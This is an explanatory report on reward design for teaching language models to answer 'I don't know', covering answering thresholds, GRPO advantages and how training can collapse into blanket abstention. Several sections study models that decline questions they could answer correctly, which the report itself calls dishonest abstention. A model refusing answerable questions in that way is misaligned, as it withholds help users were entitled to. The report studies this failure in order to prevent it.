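# Training language models to abstain honestly: constraints compared with tuned reward bonuses

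## Training a model to say it does not know

Abstention training teaches a language model to decline a question, usually by replying "I don't know", when its answer would probably be wrong. A model that lacks a fact will often give a fluent, specific and false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Early methods trained the model on questions it had failed, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers practice questions, a grader scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

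Designers must decide how much to reward a model for saying "I don't know." If the reward is too small, the model guesses, and if it is too large, the model abstains on questions it could have answered. Designers can set the reward by hand and accept the resulting abstention rate, or they can specify the error rate they will tolerate and let an algorithm adjust the reward during training until the model meets that rate. Both approaches use the same arithmetic and much the same training procedure.

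### Three outcomes and their rates

When a question has a single right answer, such as a date or a name, a response can be classed as correct, wrong, or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) concede in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this classification is crude, since an unsure speaker can also hedge, leave out the doubtful detail, or ask a question. But responses in the three categories are easy to count, and most of the research uses them.

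Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, while selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Error rate and selective risk are easy to confuse, and neither means much without coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model has an error rate of 0.05%, against the bolder model's 8%. It also correctly answers fewer than 5% of all questions, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

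Zhang and colleagues point out that even a model that withheld answers at random would lower its error rate, though it would not be choosing well when to abstain. So the reason for an abstention matters. The correctness probability, q, is the chance that the model's answer to a given question is right. Abstention is honest when the model abstains because q is low, but not when it withholds an answer it could have given correctly. The extreme case is blanket abstention, where the model declines nearly every question, including those it can answer, which makes its error rate very low but leaves it useless.

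### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, and found that nine give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade responses on a ten-point scale, and its marking guide may still place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

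Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so a guess can only help. Whatever the model's evidence about a question, at least one candidate answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Students guess on exams without negative marking for the same reason.

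*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in the scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first, although it makes more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. The researchers repeated the test with each question stating the scoring rule and telling the model to guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. On the questions where it stopped abstaining, it gave roughly one right answer for every ten wrong ones. If the new wording did not change its other answers,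 most of its earlier abstentions were honest.

If each wrong answer in the table cancelled one correct answer, GPT-5-mini would score 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 and o4-mini would score −56.2. This would rightly reverse their ranking, but a model that declined all 4,326 questions would score 0 and beat them both.

### How the reward reaches the model

A benchmark grades a finished model. When a designer uses the same scoring as a training reward, it changes the model directly through policy-gradient fine-tuning.

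This procedure starts from a model that already answers questions and gives every possible response some probability. The training program samples a few responses to a question, scores them, and subtracts a baseline from each score. The baseline is roughly the model's usual score on that question, and the difference is the response's advantage. The program then adjusts the model's internal weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

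Much of the work on abstention uses a version called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, gets its baseline from a second model, typically of comparable size, which has to learn to predict scores. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

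GRPO uses a group-normalised advantage, which depends entirely on how a response compares with the other responses to the same question. Large groups are therefore common with GRPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The *DeepSeekMath* runs drew 64 responses per question.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and a model gives eight responses to one question, of which four are correct, two are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. Correct responses have an advantage of about +0.90, abstentions −0.30 and wrong answers −1.51, so training makes abstention less likely on this question. On a harder question with one correct response, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean falls to −0.5 and each abstention has an advantage of about +0.71, so training makes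 abstention more likely even though its reward is still 0.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains with this reward and uses a group of two responses, one an abstention and the other wrong, to explain why the middle value matters. Under a two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything that is not correct, both rewards equal the group's mean, so both advantages are zero and the update cannot favour either response. With 0 for the abstention, the advantages become +1 and −1. If the group also contains a correct response, the two-valued reward discourages abstentions as strongly as errors, and in the paper's training runs it drove abstention almost to zero.

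The remaining part is the KL anchor, a penalty meant to stop the model from drifting into odd behaviour that the grader happens to score well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy, usually the model at the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* sets the multiple at 0.04. Some later variants omit the anchor, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which does so for simplicity and to save memory.

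### The answering threshold

How likely must an answer be to be right before it is worth giving? Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the error penalty. A model that answers a question with correctness probability q earns on average

q − (1 − q)λ = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when

q > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. At λ = 0 it is 0, which is right-or-wrong grading again: always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should print the threshold t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) for an error, which is the same formula solved for λ. (Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, and so does their 2026 article.)

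C. K. Chow derived this rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and later work usually states it in terms of losses. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0, and declining c, so the machine should answer only if its most probable label has a probability above 1 − c. Relative to a correct answer, an abstention forgoes 1 and an error forgoes 1 + λ, so c = 1/(1 + λ), and the threshold 1 − c is λ/(1 + λ), as before. The same paper points out that applying the rule requires only determining whether q is above the threshold, not its exact value. With a threshold of 0.8, the machine should answer whether q is 0.88 or 0.96.

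All this describes an ideal maximiser of expected score. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under some conditions gradient training does not arrive at the same policy.

### Bonus and penalty are one knob

Other designers pay for abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, "I don't know" earns a reward of its own, which the researchers tune. Call such an abstention bonus r. Answering now has to beat r, where before it had to beat 0:

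(1 + λ)q − λ > r, which means q > (λ + r) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 and r = 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Chow's rule also covers this case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the threshold through a ratio, which divides the extra cost of a rejection over a correct answer by the extra cost of an error over a correct answer. Rewards are negative costs, so a correct answer costs −1, an error λ and an abstention −r. The ratio is then (1 − r)/(1 + λ), which is the largest chance of error at which answering has at least as high an expected reward as abstaining. Subtracting this ratio from one gives the threshold derived above.

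For the ideal policy, the designer's two settings are equivalent to a single one. Subtracting r from all three rewards does not change how they compare, and dividing by 1 − r then makes a correct answer worth 1 again.

| Reward scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and bonus | 1 | −λ | r |
| After subtracting r | 1 − r | −(λ + r) | 0 |
| After dividing by 1 − r | 1 | −(λ + r)/(1 − r) | 0 |

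For λ = 1 and r = 0.3, the equivalent penalty is 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86, which gives the same threshold of 1.86/2.86 = 0.65. Adding a bonus of 0.3 in effect nearly doubles the penalty for an error. The rescaling works only when r is below 1. At r = 1, abstaining earns the same reward as an answer certain to be correct, so the ideal policy has no reason to answer anything. Kalai and colleagues make the same conversion in the other direction in their 2026 article, where a rule that deducts 3 points for an error is strategically the same as one that deducts nothing and gives 75% credit for abstaining.

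Under GRPO the two schemes are equivalent in a stronger sense. Subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. Rewards of (1, −1, 0.3) and (1, −1.86, 0) for correct, wrong and abstain therefore give each response the same advantage, apart from rounding, so training is the same under both. Plain policy-gradient training lacks the division, so the second scheme's reward gradient is about 1.4 times as large relative to the KL term, though in the same direction. Many published reward designs differ less than they appear to, which becomes clear when each is written as a single penalty for wrong answers.

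### Five groups of questions

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a model is given five equally large groups of questions, with correctness probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. If it answers everything, it is correct on 57% of questions and wrong on 43%. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the ideal policy answers the first three groups and declines the rest. All figures in the table are shares of the full set of questions.

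| q of the group | Ideal policy at λ = 1 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | answer | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 | answer | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.60 | answer | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.40 | abstain | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.10 | abstain | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All groups | | 47% | 13% | 40% |

Coverage is 60%, and the model answers 13% of all questions incorrectly, so selective risk is about 22%. Correct answers have fallen by 10 percentage points and errors by 30, raising the average score from 0.14 to 0.34. Declining 40% of questions at random would have been far worse, leaving the model correct on 34% of questions and wrong on 26%.

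Any penalty λ between about 0.67 and 1.5 yields the same policy as a penalty of 1, because it puts the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Just above 1.5, the model abstains on the whole 0.60 group, so coverage drops to 40% and the error rate to 5%. The bonus of 0.3 has this effect because it is equivalent to a penalty of 1.86.

Each further group the model declines removes less error. Declining the 0.10 group lowers coverage by 20 points and error by 18. Declining the 0.40 group removes 12 more points of error, and the remaining groups would remove 8, 4 and 1. Chow proved a general version of this, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. On the curve of error against abstention, the slope at any point equals the rejection threshold, which is the chance of error at which the machine begins to decline. In this report's notation, the threshold is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1,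 the ideal policy keeps abstaining as long as each abstention removes more than half an error on average.

Choosing λ sets a slope, but where on the curve that slope falls depends on the questions. If a second group at q = 0.60 replaces the easiest group and λ stays at 1, the ideal policy is wrong on 20% of questions, up from 13%. The increase is justified if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but the true harm is hard to know. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm in the real world, but call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. A designer may find it easier to set a maximum error rate and let training search for the penalty that keeps the model below it. On the harder mix of questions, such a model would abstain more than one trained with λ fixed at 1, and would withhold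 some answers that were worth giving under that penalty.

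## Fixed abstention rewards: measured effects and blanket abstention

A fixed abstention reward determines when an ideal policy abstains, but how often a trained model abstains also depends on the questions, the starting model, the grader and the length of training. In experiments since 2025, a reward that worked well for one group of researchers has produced blanket abstention for another.

### Three rewards in place of two

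Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. They compared the two-valued reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else) with the three-valued one, which gives 0 for abstaining. They repeated the three-valued run with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. With an error penalty of 1, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the answering threshold at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively.

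| Training on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention reward −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention reward 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention reward 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward with 0 for abstaining lowered the rate of correct answers by 3.7 points and the rate of errors by 20.1 points. Much of the new abstention looks honest, because the share of abstentions rose during training on questions where every sampled response was either wrong or an abstention, and fell where at least one response was correct. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest.

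Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best abstention reward. But they score the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the training reward with an abstention reward of 0. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained at 0.5 would lead by about two points. They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the starting model had missed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the list of unknown questions going out of date as training changed the model.

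The same reward gave very different abstention rates on other question sets. The model trained with an abstention reward of 0 abstained on 21% of NaturalQuestions, 33% of HotpotQA and 69% of MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts together. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 26% on CRAG and 51% on MuSiQue. A model that correctly applied a threshold of 0.5 would be right on more than half of its answers on any question set, so this one fell slightly short on MuSiQue.

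The grader mattered even more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrong and almost none right, and abstained on the rest. They say the language-model judge catches nuances that rules miss. A checker that marks correct answers wrong because of their wording lowers the probability of being graded correct, which training responds to, and a fixed abstention reward does not adjust to compensate.

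### A sweep of the abstention reward

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, with each of four abstention rewards. A correct answer earned 1 and an error −1. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice items from medical entrance exams, to which the researchers added an "I Don't Know" option.

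| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

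Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and its abstention rose sharply once the threshold passed that figure. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the sweep, and never came close to blanket abstention. Granite's 100% abstention rate also looks excessive. At a reward of 0, it had answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. Those questions would have been worth answering even at a threshold of 0.65, although about 20 answers are weak evidence.

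On Hendrycks MATH, a set of open-ended problems, Granite used the "I don't know" option on only 0.03% of problems before training. GRPO can only make a response more likely if it appears among the samples, so with eight samples per problem, there were initially almost no abstentions for the reward to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

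Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. The same abstention reward of −0.25 then led to 81.2% abstention and 8.6% correct answers. Abstention fell to 26% only when they lowered the reward to −0.6, and to about 5% only at −0.95, which is barely better than the reward for an error.

On MedMCQA, preparation had the opposite effect and reduced abstention. With an abstention reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions without preparation, 73% after fine-tuning with a random 30% of answers replaced by "I don't know", and 7% after fine-tuning on its own mistakes.

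### Different penalties for logic puzzles

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) kept the abstention reward at 0 and varied the error penalty λ. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy. They used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, with no KL anchor.

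With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. With a penalty of 5, judging from the published scores, it solved about 66%, got 0.6% wrong and abstained on about a third. Models trained with penalties from 1 to 5 abstained more on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%), as they should if they abstain honestly.

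The runs produced models at different points on a trade-off curve, and each outperformed the others when scored with a penalty close to the one it was trained with. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when scored without one and −2.36 when scored with a penalty of 20 per error. The model trained with a penalty of 5 averaged 0.66 and 0.55 under the same two conditions.

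At a penalty of 20, training ended in blanket abstention, which earns a reward of 0. The model trained at a penalty of 5 would have earned 0.55 under the same penalty of 20, so a better policy was available. The run at a penalty of 10 also came close to blanket abstention. Around step 80 of 312, the model was abstaining on about 90% of all puzzles and on 97% of the easy ones, but by step 300 its overall abstention rate had settled at about 40%. Mohamadi and colleagues take this recovery as evidence that the model had kept its ability to solve puzzles and was adjusting its willingness to answer.

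The model's starting point helps explain these swings. At first, about 40% of responses ran past the length limit, and each received a penalty one and a half times the error penalty. At any error penalty above 1, answering everything therefore lost points on average until the model learned to write shorter solutions. For a penalty of 10, the paper's main text reports an error rate below 1%, but an appendix caption reports 10–15%. The exact rates therefore deserve some caution, though the order of the models along the curve is more reliable.

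### What the designers tuned

In all of these studies, the designers chose a reward and then measured the resulting abstention rate, rather than specifying a rate in advance. Wei and colleagues tried three abstention rewards and two graders, and searched over batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths. Jha and colleagues repeated their sweep for different models, question sets and preparatory stages, and found that the best reward varied among them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained six models, one for each penalty.

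Mohamadi and colleagues think λ should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does. If a wrong medical answer does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, they would set λ to 100 and accept whatever abstention rate follows as correct. This argument is sound for an ideal policy. But it needs an estimate of harm, which they admit may be hard to make, and it needs training to reach the ideal policy for the chosen penalty, which their own run at λ = 20 failed to do.

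The popular choice of rewards, 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, also sets a threshold, though less deliberately. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this choice fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the training questions are. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for preferring an abstention reward to a cap on the abstention rate. Their system can stop partway through an answer when its estimated chance of success falls below the reward. It has to make each of these decisions separately, and a fixed reward gives it a value to compare with each time, whereas a cap applies to all the decisions together. They describe the reward as a "tunable hyperparameter controlling the abstention rate," which is fair, though the tuning is done by trial and error.

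Low penalties do not guarantee low abstention either. In *EchoSpec* (2026), which trains models that search for evidence, an error penalty of 0.1 should have made answering worthwhile whenever the probability of being correct was above 0.09. Within 50 steps of standard GRPO, the models were abstaining on 61–79% of the questions they had the means to answer. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

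### How the gate closes

*KARL* (2026) reports a pilot study with the same rewards that worked well for Wei and colleagues: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention grew quickly in early training, and the model never recovered. Early on, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such a group the abstentions always have a positive advantage. Once nearly every sample is an abstention, most groups contain only abstentions, so their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. If a model answers a question one time in a thousand and training draws eight samples per group, 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions.

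Che and colleagues try to explain why the KL anchor does not prevent blanket abstention, even though a model that has stopped answering has drifted far from its starting point.

They describe the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that the model computes for each question. At v = 2 it answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −7 about once in 1,100 times. Answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is σ(v)m. Its slope, which determines how strongly training pushes on the gate, is

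σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

The term σ′(v) is the saturation factor. It is 0.25 when the gate is half open and approaches zero as the gate closes. This much was familiar from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The new observation concerns the anchor. If the gate started at v₀, the slope of the KL divergence between the current gate and the starting gate is

σ′(v) × (v − v₀),

so with an anchor of strength β, the total push on the gate for a single question is

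σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The anchor pulls the gate v back toward its starting value v₀ with strength βσ′(v)|v − v₀|. For a gate that starts at 2, the pull is 0.5β when the gate has fallen to 0. When the gate has fallen to −7, it is 4.5 times as far from its starting value, but the pull is only about 0.008β because σ′(v) is much smaller. The reward's push weakens along with the anchor's pull.

The total penalty for abstaining on everything is also limited. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, the KL divergence at complete abstention is about 2.1. With the anchor strength (β) of 0.001 used by Wei and colleagues, this would subtract only 0.002 points of reward. Standard training does not penalise the divergence in the other direction, from the starting model to the current one. That penalty would grow without limit as the answering rate approached zero, and would keep the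 model answering at a rate roughly proportional to β. A bonus for randomness in the model's choices, another common stabiliser, fades by the same factor as the usual anchor.

### The three conditions

The vanishing factor alone does not produce blanket abstention. When a question is worth answering, m is positive, so training still pushes the model towards answering, however weakly. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own independent gate, training with a weak anchor would settle on the right decision for practically all of them. In the class of models they analyse, the collapse they derive occurs only when three conditions all hold.

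- **Answering everything loses score.** The average correctness probability over the training questions is below the answering threshold, so the average m is negative.
- **The questions share a bounded readout.** The gate for every question is v = c₀ + c₄φ, where φ is an internal signal between 0 and 1 that carries some information about q, and the numbers c₀ and c₄ are common to all questions.
- **Abstention is an action.** The model chooses during training whether to answer, and learns nothing about its answer when it declines.

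The earlier example shows how the conditions combine. It has five equal groups of questions, with correctness probabilities from 0.95 down to 0.10. A model that answers everything is right 57% of the time, so at λ = 1 its average score is still positive and no collapse should follow. The average turns negative when λ exceeds about 1.33. At λ = 3, the values of m from the easiest group to the hardest are 0.8, 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −2.6. The ideal policy answers only the first two groups and earns an average of 0.20 per question.

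A model that at first barely distinguishes the groups gets the average push, which is −0.72. The quickest way to respond is to lower c₀, which closes the gate on all five groups, including the two worth answering. To reopen it for those two alone, the model has to make its gate depend much more steeply on φ. Because φ cannot exceed 1, this requires a large c₄, and c₄ grows only with the logarithm of training time while the gate is nearly shut. The model can still escape, but the time it takes is exponential in the steepness required, which is why Che and colleagues call the closed state a plateau.

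*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a similar account, tracking the answering rate a and the accuracy q of the answers. In its equations, a changes in proportion to a(1 − a), the same saturation factor, and q improves in proportion to a, because a model gets better at solving only by attempting. A model that starts below the threshold may therefore stop answering before it becomes accurate enough for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. In the paper's experiments, training with an error penalty led to fewer correct submissions and more responses cut off at the length limit.

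### Why the reward curve looks healthy

Suppose that at λ = 3 the model answers the same share of questions in all five groups. When that share is 88%, the mean reward is −0.72 × 0.88, or about −0.63. It rises to −0.07 when the share falls to 10%, and to −0.007 at 1%. The training reward curve rises steadily and levels off just below zero, with the same shape as in a successful run. The only sign of a problem is that the ideal policy would have reached 0.20.

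The shape of the rise follows from the gate equation. When the gate is nearly closed, σ′(v) is almost equal to the answering rate p, so p falls at a rate of 0.72p². The solution is p ≈ 1/(0.72t), where t is training time, and the mean reward is −0.72p ≈ −1/t. Che and colleagues prove, without assuming equal gates, that the shortfall below zero shrinks like 1/t up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations, curves for anchor strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01 nearly coincided, so tuning the anchor within that range would not have prevented the collapse.

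The simulations used two kinds of question, with correctness probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. At a penalty of 4.5, the best policy would have answered 3.5%, 25.9% or 46.9% of questions, depending on how well the internal signal separated the two kinds. The trained policy answered none in all three cases. At a penalty of 1, the average correctness probability of 0.55 was above the threshold for answering, and the trained policy reached the optimum.

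### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. Of the training questions, 80% were hard for the model (measured accuracy between 15% and 35%) and 20% were easy (at least 90%). The penalty was 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82. Each response had to begin with a token marking it as an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering from the model without sampling. To rule out division by the standard deviation as a cause, they used an estimator that omits it.

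The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. In all three runs, each with a different random seed, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. This abstention was dishonest by any definition, because the model could still answer correctly. When forced to respond, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout, and for at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, the researchers could show with 95% confidence that accuracy was above the threshold at every checkpoint.

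In a control run with the same data and random numbers, the researchers set the reward signal from the hard questions to zero but kept the KL penalty on those questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, in all three seeds. The reward from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to abstain on the easy ones in the collapsed runs. At the end of those runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control had a size of 108.

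The reward gave the model little incentive to answer the easy questions rather than abstain on everything. After a manual audit of the grading, average accuracy on the mixture was about 46%, so a model that answered everything lost about 2 points per question. Answering only the easiest fifth would have earned roughly 0.15 points per question. Blanket abstention achieves more than 90% of the improvement from answering everything to answering only that fifth.

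A single run with the 7B version of the model eventually recovered in part. This model was more cautious to begin with. When it was allowed to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean rose only to 0.65 because the model still refused a sizeable minority of easy questions. The recovery fits the prediction of a long plateau, though one run is not enough to establish how long plateaus usually last. A team with a budget of a few thousand steps would have seen only the collapse.

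### Why some fixed rewards work

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with the success of Wei and colleagues. At λ = 1, answering everything loses score only if average accuracy is below 50%, and accuracy on training questions that come with retrieved documents plausibly stays above that. In the published figures, Llama before training was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it answered with documents, just above that threshold.

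The explanation fits less well when the model has no documents. Qwen2.5 7B was initially right on 39% of the CRAG questions it answered, and the model trained with the three-valued reward still answered a third of the questions, with 74% accuracy. If that model was also trained without documents, answering everything probably lost points on average, yet the model did not collapse into blanket abstention. This is consistent with the theory, in which losing points is necessary but not sufficient for collapse. However, it means a designer cannot use average accuracy to predict whether a given run will collapse.

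A penalty of 1 does not reliably prevent blanket abstention either, as *KARL* and the Granite sweep both showed. AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard that scores correct answers 1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0, had more than 36 leading models at its launch in 2025, and only three scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training at λ = 1 on such questions would start at least 33 of them drifting towards abstention, assuming each model refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off. A model's score is zero when the penalty equals its ratio of correct to wrong answers. They calculated this ratio for four models and got values from 0.73 to 1.17, so no single penalty suits all four.

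The experiments were limited to two models from one family and short factual questions, in mixtures the researchers built so that answering everything would lose score. The models also faced a forced choice at the first token, whereas in ordinary use a model may reason for a paragraph before it declines. Nobody has tested the mechanism on refusals of that kind. The proofs do not fully cover ordinary transformers like those tested, in which the same weights produce both the decision and the answer. Granite, which comes from a different family, offers some support because it stopped answering once the threshold passed its average accuracy. However, Jha and colleagues did not force it to answer afterwards, so how much it could still have got right is unknown.

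## Ad hoc reweighting of the abstention reward during training

GRPO samples several responses to each training question, so their scores give a rough estimate of whether the current model can answer it. A fixed abstention reward doesn't use this estimate, so declining an easy question earns as much as declining a hopeless one. Several research groups have therefore made abstaining earn more when the sampled answers are mostly wrong and less when they are mostly right. This reweighting is ad hoc because the designer writes the rule directly, without reference to a target error or abstention rate.

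Under a fixed reward, comparing responses within the group already discourages abstention on easy questions and encourages it on hard ones. A reweighting rule may only strengthen this effect, or it may also move the answering threshold, the point where the effect switches between encouraging and discouraging abstention.

### A correction after normalisation

*TIAR* keeps the usual rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Each training step runs as follows.

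1. Sample eight responses to each question and score them.
2. Compute the group-normalised advantages as usual.
3. Count the correct and the wrong responses. If all eight are abstentions, change nothing.
4. Otherwise, estimate p as the number of correct responses divided by the number of attempted answers.
5. Add s(1 − 2p) to the advantage of every abstention, and leave the other advantages alone.
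6. Update the model with the altered advantages.

The strength s is 1 in the main experiments. The table applies the correction to three groups, each with four abstentions.

| Correct / wrong / abstained | p | Usual advantage of an abstention | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 / 4 | 0.25 | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.88 |
| 2 / 2 / 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 / 1 / 4 | 0.75 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.88 |

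The correction more than doubles the advantage of an abstention but never reverses it. If a is the share of responses that attempt an answer, p is the probability that an attempt is correct, and σ is the group's standard deviation, the usual advantage of an abstention is a(1 − 2p)/σ. The correction changes this to (1 − 2p)(a/σ + s), where s sets the size of the correction. Because a/σ + s is always positive, the advantage still changes sign at p = 0.5, as it does under the fixed reward. Raising s therefore would not help a designer who wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 75% likely to be right.

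Setting the abstention reward itself to 1 − 2p, though simpler, also changes the advantages of the other responses. In the first group in the table, an abstention reward of 0.5 raises the mean reward from −0.25 to 0 and cuts the correct response's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26, so a rare correct answer to a hard question gets less reinforcement. *TIAR* calls this the coupling problem and compares changing the reward before normalisation with keeping it fixed. The change lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points, from 67.07% to 66.31%, with losses on 16 datasets and gains on 6. Abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions the model made, rose by only 0.15.

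The evidence for the finished method is thin. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which has 31 question sets. Many of its questions call for abstention because they lack context or rest on a false premise, so F1 on them is only indirect evidence of honest abstention. The paper reports that the method had the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count uses one question set per category, pools the two models and includes ties. Across the whole benchmark, the Llama version had higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24, roughly what chance would produce if the two methods were equally good. Every result comes from one run with one random seed.

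At a strength of 0.3 both metrics fell, which the paper describes as a collapse. Most of the drop was in accuracy on one dataset, FreshQA, which fell from 54% to 37%. The paper concludes that a small correction destabilises training, but variation between runs could also explain why 0.3 did worse than both 0 and 1. The averages are also hard to reconcile, because the fixed reward has an F1 of 72.45 in the coupling test, above the 71.9 that the paper gives as the best for any strength.

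### Rules that move the threshold

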